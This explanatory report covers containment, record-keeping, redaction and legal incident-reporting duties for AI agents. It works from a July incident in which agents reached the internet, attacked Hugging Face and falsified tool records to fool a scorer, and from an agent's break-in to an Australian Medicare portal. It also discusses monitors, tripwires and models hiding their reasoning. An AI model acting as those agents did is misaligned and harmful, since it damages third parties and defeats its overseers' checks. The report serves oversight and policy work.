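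On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs |
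| Activity before the alert that led to a shutdown | More than 11 days after agents regained internet access | Up to three days |
| What raised the alert | Unusual use of accounts and credentials | Traffic through Tor |
| From alert to shutdown | More than five and a half hours before responders began stopping runs | All runs ended within an hour |

AISI's response was much faster, though its task was much smaller. It probably helped that the people who read the alert had set up the test and could stop it. But the hour is counted from the alert, and the agents had been active since 25 July. AISI says that general security monitoring caught them after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The member of the public who warned about the malware had also noticed part of the problem, but had no obvious way to know whose agent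 it was.

Ending the runs also did not remove what the agents had left behind. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove such material and notify the people the agents had contacted. AISI reported these timings itself and was planning an independent review with METR.

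### When agents act faster than people can read

An agent can upload a file and obtain secrets in three minutes, while a responder may need ten just to understand the alert. Automatic stopping removes that delay, but it also acts on false alerts. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the share of alerts that are real, p, and on two costs. Stopping is the better choice on average when

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

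For the detector whose alerts are right 8.7% of the time, an automatic stop is justified only if the harm it would prevent in a real incident is more than about 10.5 times the harm a needless stop causes. Pausing a single test run for half an hour does little harm, so an automatic pause would easily be justified. Stopping a hospital's scheduling agents 100 times a day would not be justified unless the real incidents were very serious. With the careful second check, the required ratio falls to about 4.2.

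Automatic stopping is best suited to events that almost never happen innocently. If a sandbox should have no internet access, a successful connection to an outside website justifies a pause, whatever the agent's reason. An agent using a fake password that no legitimate task needs also justifies one. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, though it does not describe them in detail. It eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

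People are more useful when whether an action is allowed depends on the task. In a hacking test, an automatic rule against attacking software would stop every agent doing the assigned work. A rule based on the target would work better, but someone still has to decide whether an attack on an unexpected target resulted from a mistake in the rules or was an escape.

When software pauses an agent, the agent stops at once, and a person has time to read the record and decide whether to resume or end the run. The pause should last until someone makes that decision. Otherwise, the agent could restart without review because a responder missed a page. The company also has to watch for deliberate triggers, because an attacker who learns what causes a pause could use it to stop healthy agents or hide a real incident among false ones.

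Another model can check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI offers customers a mode called auto-review, in which a model examines tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Checking first delays each such action slightly, but responders do not have to act faster than the agent to stop it. False alerts are still a problem, because each needless question makes the user more likely to approve the next one without reading it.

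## How much of the record to show, and to whom

A responder with three minutes to stop an agent can use only a few lines of the record. The developer who repairs the fault needs more, and an investigator who arrives a month later may need parts that nobody thought important at the time. Some of those parts could harm a customer or help an attacker if everyone could read them. An operator has to decide whether to keep each part of the record, who may read it and how soon. The operator can lift an access restriction later but can't recover a part that has been deleted.

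### The case for showing everything

Nobody can list in advance the questions an incident will raise. The METR and Redwood Research investigators, for example, learned of the falsified tool records only after OpenAI added a broader set of transcripts to its narrow first selection.

Outsiders may also recognise something that a company's own staff would miss. Hugging Face's investigators found the network name of OpenAI's package store in their evidence. If they had published it immediately, someone at OpenAI might have recognised it before 20 July.

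Full publication also prevents operators from hiding their own failures. A company that selects which records to release is selecting the evidence about its own conduct. OpenAI's table of key events omits the 27 June alert. This may have been an innocent editorial choice, since the table deals mostly with what agents did, but readers cannot tell whether it was.

### What each reason for withholding costs

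The coding agent in the invoicing example read three customers' records, so its transcript may contain their names, addresses and debts. Few readers need this personal data. But if the operator deletes it, nobody can tell which customers to notify or whether one of them also appears in another incident. The operator can instead replace each name with a fixed code, such as K-207, and keep the list of codes and names somewhere safer. Readers can then see when a customer reappears without learning who it is. Codes don't guarantee anonymity, because an unusually large debt may identify a customer to anyone who knows the business. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the format of agent logs should include privacy protections from the start, such as rules on who may read the logs and how long the company keeps them.

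The case for removal is strongest for passwords and access keys. A working password in a log is a security risk, and in July an agent found a private key in a log. Investigators rarely need the password itself, but they need to know which one an agent used. If the log replaces every password with "[removed]", they cannot tell whether the helper used the same old password as the coding agent. Credentials can also connect incidents, as when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored. Replacing each credential with an identifier such as "database credential 14" preserves these connections without revealing the secret. This works only for credentials the company knows about, and a filter that looks for anything resembling a password will miss some.

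A detailed account of a break-in can help attackers repeat it, and agents can read it too. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the July incident tried to falsify their transcripts because of what they had read in the paper that describes ExploitGym. But keeping the details secret prevents other companies from looking for the same weakness in their own systems. Delaying publication is often enough to reduce the risk. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay should have a fixed end date, or a company could prolong it by leaving the repair unfinished.

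Trade secrets are harder to separate from the diagnosis. To learn why an agent broke a rule, an investigator may need to know how the developer trained it, which competitors would also like to know. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past negotiations who said that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Sometimes a company can hide a number and still give its rough size. In their report on the July incident, the investigators describe one agent's remaining budget only as "large," which lets readers understand why another agent handed over its work without letting them calculate how much computing the attack used. When even a rough description would reveal too much, the company can show the material to an outside evaluator who publishes only conclusions, though the public then has to trust the evaluator.

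Limited human attention is a poor reason to record less, because a responder can start with a summary and open the full record when necessary. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies not to log every reasoning step and tool call, because storing and processing them all would cost too much. That is reasonable for low-risk agents, but for an agent with access to customer data, it would be safer to keep everything for a few weeks and preserve the relevant part after an alert.

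A company may also want to withhold something because it is embarrassing, and may cite confidentiality as an excuse. An outside reader should therefore be able to see the reason given for each removal and challenge it.

### How information disappears by accident

Suppose a company's agents carry out 5,000 tasks in a month, and the dashboard shows 4,960 successes and 40 failures. It doesn't show that in 300 of the successful tasks, the system had to isolate an agent and run the task again.

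| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without an isolation | 4,660 | 93.2% |
| Succeeded after an isolation and a rerun | 300 | 6.0% |
| Failed | 40 | 0.8% |

The success rate is correct, but it hides isolations in 6% of tasks, more than seven for every failed task. The number of isolations may be higher, because some of the 40 failed tasks may also have included one. If only 50 tasks had needed an isolation the month before, the number would have grown sixfold with no change in the success rate. This happens when automatic recovery reports only the final result. The company should report all three rows and keep the record of the first attempt when it reruns a task.

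Averages can hide where isolations happen. If all 300 came from a group of 400 database tasks, agents were isolated in 75% of those tasks and in none of the other 4,600. A dashboard that showed only the company-wide rate of 6% would make a serious local fault look like a mild general one.

Sampling can remove all the evidence. A company that keeps full records for one task in 100 would expect to keep about three of the 300 isolations, with a 5% chance of keeping none. Sampling is worse when each agent decides separately what to keep. If a task passes through four agents and each keeps 10% of its records at random, only one task in 10,000 leaves a complete trace, so the company would probably have none from the month. If the agents instead choose by task identifier, they all keep records for the same 10% of tasks, which leaves about 500 complete traces. Choosing after a task ends is better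 still, because the system can then keep the records of every task with an isolation.

Short retention periods have a similar effect when people notice an incident late. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, 91 days after an agent first wrote a file to the package store. With a 30-day limit, the company would have lost its records of the first message and of the team's observation in May. Even a 90-day limit would have deleted the record of that first file one day before OpenAI made the connection.

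AI summaries lose information in a less predictable way. The METR and Redwood investigators often relied on analysis agents that managed several layers of other agents. If each layer has a 90% chance of passing on an important detail, the detail has a 73% chance of getting through three layers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who wrote that the analysis agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Missing details are the hardest of these problems to notice because nothing in the summary shows that they were left out.

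### Should the record include an agent's reasoning?

Logging an agent's reasoning text and showing it to people are separate decisions, and the case for logging is stronger. The reasoning text is useful because actions often leave the motive unclear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action does not by itself show that a model knowingly worked against its developer, since closer study of such cases has largely produced benign explanations. In July, Hugging Face had only the actions, and it inferred a motive that the transcripts only partly support.

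Experiments support using the reasoning text, with some caution. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The cheating included making a program exit before any tests ran. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

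Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a long and complicated plan is hard to carry out without written reasoning. All of these models are old by now.

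The July transcripts, in which agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, are newer evidence from a real incident. But the text was sometimes hard to understand, and Wijk and colleagues used angle brackets in their paraphrases to mark parts whose meaning they were unsure of. The transcripts also can't show what an agent thought but did not write.

Training could make reasoning text less informative. Baker and colleagues tested this by lowering a model's reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, because cheating could still earn reward if the reasoning didn't reveal it. Developers could apply a weaker form of this pressure by choosing whichever model version raises fewer alerts.

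If customers can read an agent's reasoning, the developer has a commercial incentive to train that reasoning to look polite and sensible. OpenAI partly relied on this argument when it hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, though it also cited competitive advantage. The argument doesn't justify hiding reasoning from investigators, who have no use for a polished version. Public databases of AI incidents usually omit the reasoning too, because companies contribute voluntarily and consider it sensitive. As a result, other developers often can't learn why an agent followed an attacker's instructions.

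The safest policy is probably to log reasoning text for all high-risk agents, restrict who can read it, and keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training reward. Investigators should treat the reasoning text as the agent's own account and compare it with independent records of what the agent did.

### Access by role and sealed originals

An operator can keep the full record and show each group of readers a different view of it. For the invoicing system, the views might be as follows.

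| Reader | Ordinary view | Further access |
|---|---|---|
| Responder on duty | Map of agents, account of the event, linked log entries | Full transcripts immediately, with a stated reason |
| Developer repairing the fault | Transcripts with codes in place of names and passwords | Particular originals, after approval |
| Internal auditor | Isolation records, all redactions and the list of who read what | Any original |
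| Outside investigator | Originals within the agreed scope | More data on request, with any refusal made public |
| Affected customer | What happened to their own data, and when | Answers from a named contact |
| Public | Counts of isolations, a timeline and the reasons for redactions | Details after a fixed delay |
| Other agents | Only what their task requires | None |

Role-based access reduces casual exposure, but it can't stop an authorised reader from copying what they see. It also depends on separation of duties. If R. Lind were both the responder and the auditor, nobody else would check how Lind used the originals.

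Responders sometimes need an original in the middle of the night, when nobody is available to approve the request. Hospitals face the same problem with patient records and use "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a restricted record in an emergency and makes them account for it later. For agent logs, it could work like this:

1. The harness encrypts each original as it writes it. Someone outside the team that runs the agents controls the decryption key.
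2. In an emergency, a responder enters a reason and the system opens the original at once.
3. The system logs the responder's name, the time, the reason and the entries opened, and notifies a second person.
4. The second person reviews the access the next day.

The procedure deters misuse but doesn't prevent it, and the deterrent depends on someone doing the review. Encryption also creates a risk, because losing the key makes the evidence unreadable.

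### Redactions that others can check

A redacted record should show where something is missing, why, and who removed it. Otherwise, a reader may take an edited sentence for a complete one. In a copy for outside readers, the database entry might look like this: "14:06, agent 412 read the record of [removal 31: customer's name; personal data; removed by K. Osei, 29 July; hash 8a3f]".

The hash allows a reader to check a later disclosure. If the company eventually releases the name, anyone can test whether it is the one that was there originally. Let m be the removed text, s a random value called a salt, and H a hash function. The procedure is:

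1. When the harness writes the entry, it generates a new salt, for example 32 random bytes.
2. It joins the salt to the text and computes c = H(s ‖ m), where ‖ means "followed by". It writes c in the log and keeps s and m in the sealed original.
3. The editor replaces the text with a visible mark that includes c.
4. To disclose the text later, the company releases both m and s. A reader recomputes the hash and compares it with c.

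The salt prevents guessing. If the company has 20,000 customers, someone with a list of their names could hash all of them in less than a second and see which result matches c. A secret 32-byte salt makes this infeasible, because that person would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The salt has to stay secret until disclosure, unlike in password databases, which usually store it openly beside the hash. Each removed passage also needs its own salt. If two passages shared one, the same name would produce the same hash in both places, and disclosing the salt for one passage would expose the other to guessing.

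Like a signature, the hash reveals only changes made after it is computed, so the harness has to compute it when it writes the entry, not when an editor removes the name. A checkpoint held by an outside witness then rules out a later swap. Hashing at that point also lets the company remove the name without breaking the log's hash chain, which contains c instead of the name.

A salted hash does not show that the text was true or that the company had a good reason to remove it. The company can still refuse to disclose the text, and if it deletes the salt, it can no longer prove what the text said. Someone with access to the originals therefore has to judge the reasons for each redaction they check. Suppose a report has 400 redactions and 20 of them are unjustified. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction, and checking 60 raises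 the chance to about 96%.

### The terms of the July investigation

METR published a proposal for independent investigations on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, under which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would establish what the agents did and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

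The investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower efforts, as a comparison with METR's list of desirable access shows.

| Access METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved | Not the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
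| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Retrain a model without parts of the data, to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective. An investigator with such a scope can answer every question accurately and still leave out what an outsider most wants to know.

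OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In several, the word "excitement" in square brackets replaces what the agent wrote, so readers can follow the argument but can't judge the tone for themselves.

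In return, the investigators could describe the terms and state whether the redactions mattered. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had used nearly the same wording for four companies. The statement is useful because the investigators had seen what was removed from their text, but it can't cover evidence that OpenAI never gave them.

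OpenAI influenced the report through its feedback as well as through redaction. After receiving that feedback, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls. They stand by their substantive conclusions. This disclosure helps readers because redaction marks would not have shown a change of emphasis.

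### Standing access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

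The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. Reuters reported most of the Anthropic terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Four months with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
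| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Can publicly question redactions without revealing their content | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report refused requests and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
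| Other restriction | Few publication limits beyond redaction | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier.

METR's terms at Anthropic look considerably better for an investigator, but they have not made much more evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,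 so readers at least know how much is missing. This report may have had more redacted than the one in August because how much AI speeds up research is closer to a trade secret than how agents broke into another company.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone studying containment. The biggest unanswered questions about July are which staff knew what and why they let a run continue, and the answers are more likely to be in staff messages than in agent transcripts. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for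 this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticised the company for approving the members of assessment teams and choosing which staff they may speak to. Some screening is reasonable, because attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces the number of copies that could leak, without requiring the company to choose whom they interview.

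Transluce's restriction on internal-only models could greatly limit who sees the findings after another incident like July's. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of that attack. Under Transluce's terms, findings about such a model would go in an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. The committee could act on them, but Hugging Face would have no right to read them.

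## Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

Transluce has access under an agreement that either side could decline to renew. Laws can give outsiders firmer rights, but the main AI laws require companies to inform regulators, not the organisations their agents have affected. These laws also don't cover most containment events.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. Most of these are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. A system's "provider" develops it and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it.

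| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | People can oversee the system and stop it | The same dates |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
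| 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

The dates in 2027 and 2028 come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Article 73 kept its original date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* shows. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so the duty does not yet seem to apply to any system. The postponement did not affect the duties for the largest general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

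The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its design later changes significantly. If a company releases a hiring agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the logging duty may never apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides which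 events are relevant. Article 12 does not specifically require tamper-evident logs or a record of delegations, isolations or blocked attempts. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough for compliance where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. In a multi-agent system, a button that stops the coding agent but leaves its helper running would probably not meet that standard.

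Six months is a reasonable minimum for keeping logs. It would have preserved OpenAI's earliest evidence of the July incident, which a 90-day limit would have deleted too soon. If an investigation lasted longer than six months, investigators would still need to save their own copy of the logs.

### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from the moment the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

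- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

These are maximum time limits. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The European Commission had to issue guidance on these rules by August 2025. It published a draft that September but does not seem to have issued a final version. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would give a deployer 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's duties.

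The draft also contains an exception that makes the two-day deadline less useful. Operators of power, water and transport networks already report incidents under other EU laws, so the draft limits Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights for AI systems that help run those networks. If an agent damaged a power grid, the incident would mainly fall under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later.

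Article 73 also protects evidence. After a serious incident, a provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The draft counts changes to log files, software updates and disabling monitoring tools as possible alterations. Resetting an agent or clearing its memory would probably count too. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so it can still act quickly. An operator who cuts an agent's network access and copies its state before repairing anything is unlikely to break this rule.

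### Containment events that need no report

According to the draft, the Act contains no duty to report an "incident" unless it has caused, or is likely to have caused, one of the listed harms.

| Event | Report under Article 73? |
|---|---|
| A network filter blocks the coding agent's connection | No, because no harm followed |
| The coding agent reads three customers' records | Probably not, because a tool for repairing invoicing software is not normally high-risk. Data protection law may require a report within 72 hours |
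| An agent escapes its sandbox in a developer's test before release | Generally no, because the duty covers systems on the EU market |
| An operator isolates a hiring agent just before it rejects applicants by ethnicity | No, because it is a near miss |
| The hiring agent rejects applicants by ethnicity for months | Yes, within 15 days of the provider learning of it |

The Commission keeps the scope narrow so that authorities aren't overwhelmed by reports that need no action, a problem responders also face when a detector flags too many harmless runs. But a blocked attempt is often the only warning before a successful one, and under this scope authorities would learn of neither until someone came to harm.

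The Article 55 duty for general-purpose models is somewhat better suited to containment events. The voluntary Code of Practice, which model providers can follow to show that they comply, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, with a first report due within five days. The duty may still not apply to a research model that a company never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

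### When several companies' agents act together

Suppose a hiring agent from company A asks a document-reading agent from company B to summarise applicants' CVs. B's agent leaves out foreign qualifications, A's agent ranks applicants using the summaries, and together the two agents exclude most people from some ethnic groups. The summaries and rankings in company A's logs look ordinary. Company B logs only the summaries, and may not know that anyone used them for hiring.

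Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each does so separately, and nothing obliges them to compare logs. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls this fragmented visibility. Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, a Canadian research institute. Providers' reports may also go to different places, because providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities and model providers report to the AI Office.

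The July amendments partly closed that second gap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and receives the serious incident reports about them. One authority therefore sees both the agent and the model if the same company makes them, but the split remains if A builds its agent on another company's model.

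Draft guidelines from May 2026 would help in some cases because they treat components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as a single system. B could not avoid the rules by calling its agent just a module. Nugteren objects that agents under separate control can cause harm together even when no combination of them serves a high-risk purpose.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) goes further and argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes a single system and a single occurrence. This slightly overstates the problem, because the draft accepts indirect causes, and two systems can both be causes of the same harm. But the draft's test of causation has a gap. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. If A's ranking method would have excluded the same applicants even with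 accurate summaries, and B's summaries would have excluded them under any ranking method, then the harm would still have occurred with either fault alone removed. Under a literal reading of the test, neither fault caused the harm, so neither company has to report it.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues are more convincing when they object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report an incident. These people may notice a pattern that no single company's logs contain. Nugteren recommends giving them a way to report, along with joint investigations and verifiable identifiers for agents. The Code of Practice for model providers acknowledges risks that arise only between agents, but Gardhouse points out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that it offers no guidance on reducing them.

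### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the largest "frontier" models. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found in January that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, though others may have qualified since.

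The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control as an example, but under the statute this counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, agents falsified tool records to deceive an automated scorer. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the scorer, so the exception for tests might not apply. Whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is open to argument.

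The public may not find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state will anonymise the summaries it publishes. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature its first annual report on 1 January 2027. SB 53 covers more of companies' internal use of AI than the EU's high-risk rules do, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

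New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had not enacted a comparable federal requirement by early December 2026, although members had proposed several.

### Standards and Australian guidance

Neither the EU nor the state laws specify a log format, so companies will depend on technical standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Companies that follow it would be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the EU formally adopted it for that purpose. A general logging standard also may not settle the problems that agents raise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which reviewed the EU's draft standards as of January, identifies transparency across chains of actions by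 several parties as one of these problems. In the United States, the security controls that NIST is preparing for multi-agent systems will be voluntary for private companies.

The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government, published on 10 August 2026, is also voluntary and makes no policy recommendations. Its first step is for organisations to work out how much governance their agents share with the agents they interact with. It also sorts deployments into three tiers.

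| Tier | Who sets the rules | In the invoicing example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The company runs the planner, the coding agent and the testing agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | A supplier's agent also sends invoices through a shared platform |
| Open environment | No central authority | The agents deal with unknown agents on the public internet |

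An organisation should then choose controls that suit the tier, decide whether to deploy the agents, keep governing them afterwards and recognise the limits of its power to act. In the invoicing company's system, an operator can isolate any agent and collect all the logs. On the shared platform, the operator needs a prior agreement before the supplier will stop its agent or hand over records. On the open internet, the operator may have nobody to ask. This approach is more useful for planning than the EU's because it starts from who can act when something goes wrong. However, it has no deadlines or penalties. Six weeks after its publication, the Australian government had to explain a case in which nobody had told it about an agent for almost three months.

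### The breach at Services Australia

In June, OpenAI researchers had an internal agent look into public spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct the events that followed.

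| Event (Australian time) | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|
| 19 June: the agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 11 September: staff see the email | About 36 hours |
| 15 September: staff confirm the vulnerability | Four days |

The Prime Minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The public learned on 24 September.

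OpenAI told the agency that the agent had made the server run commands without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. The direct harm so far seems to have been slight, but for 83 days anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it, and Services Australia had no reason to look for it. The agency also had to investigate events almost three months old. If it had kept its server logs for only 60 days, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

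OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, which it found during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and another 29 days to report it. A duty to report within days of discovery would have shortened only the second period. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. On 26 August, while the breach was still unreported, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

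The email went to an address that the public can use to report security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The address was a legitimate channel, but OpenAI knew more than an ordinary tipster because its own agent had broken in, and it could have telephoned. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the email, although it was supposed to check the inbox daily.

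None of the AI laws described above would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the breach. SB 53 requires reports to California and Article 73 requires them to European authorities, and the breach caused none of the harms that usually trigger a report. The failed attempt on the health institute was even less likely to qualify for reporting, though an alert about it might have stopped the agent before it reached Medicare. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and it would be sensible to include a duty to notify the affected organisation directly.

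### Does mandatory reporting make records less honest?

The best-known argument for sharing near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

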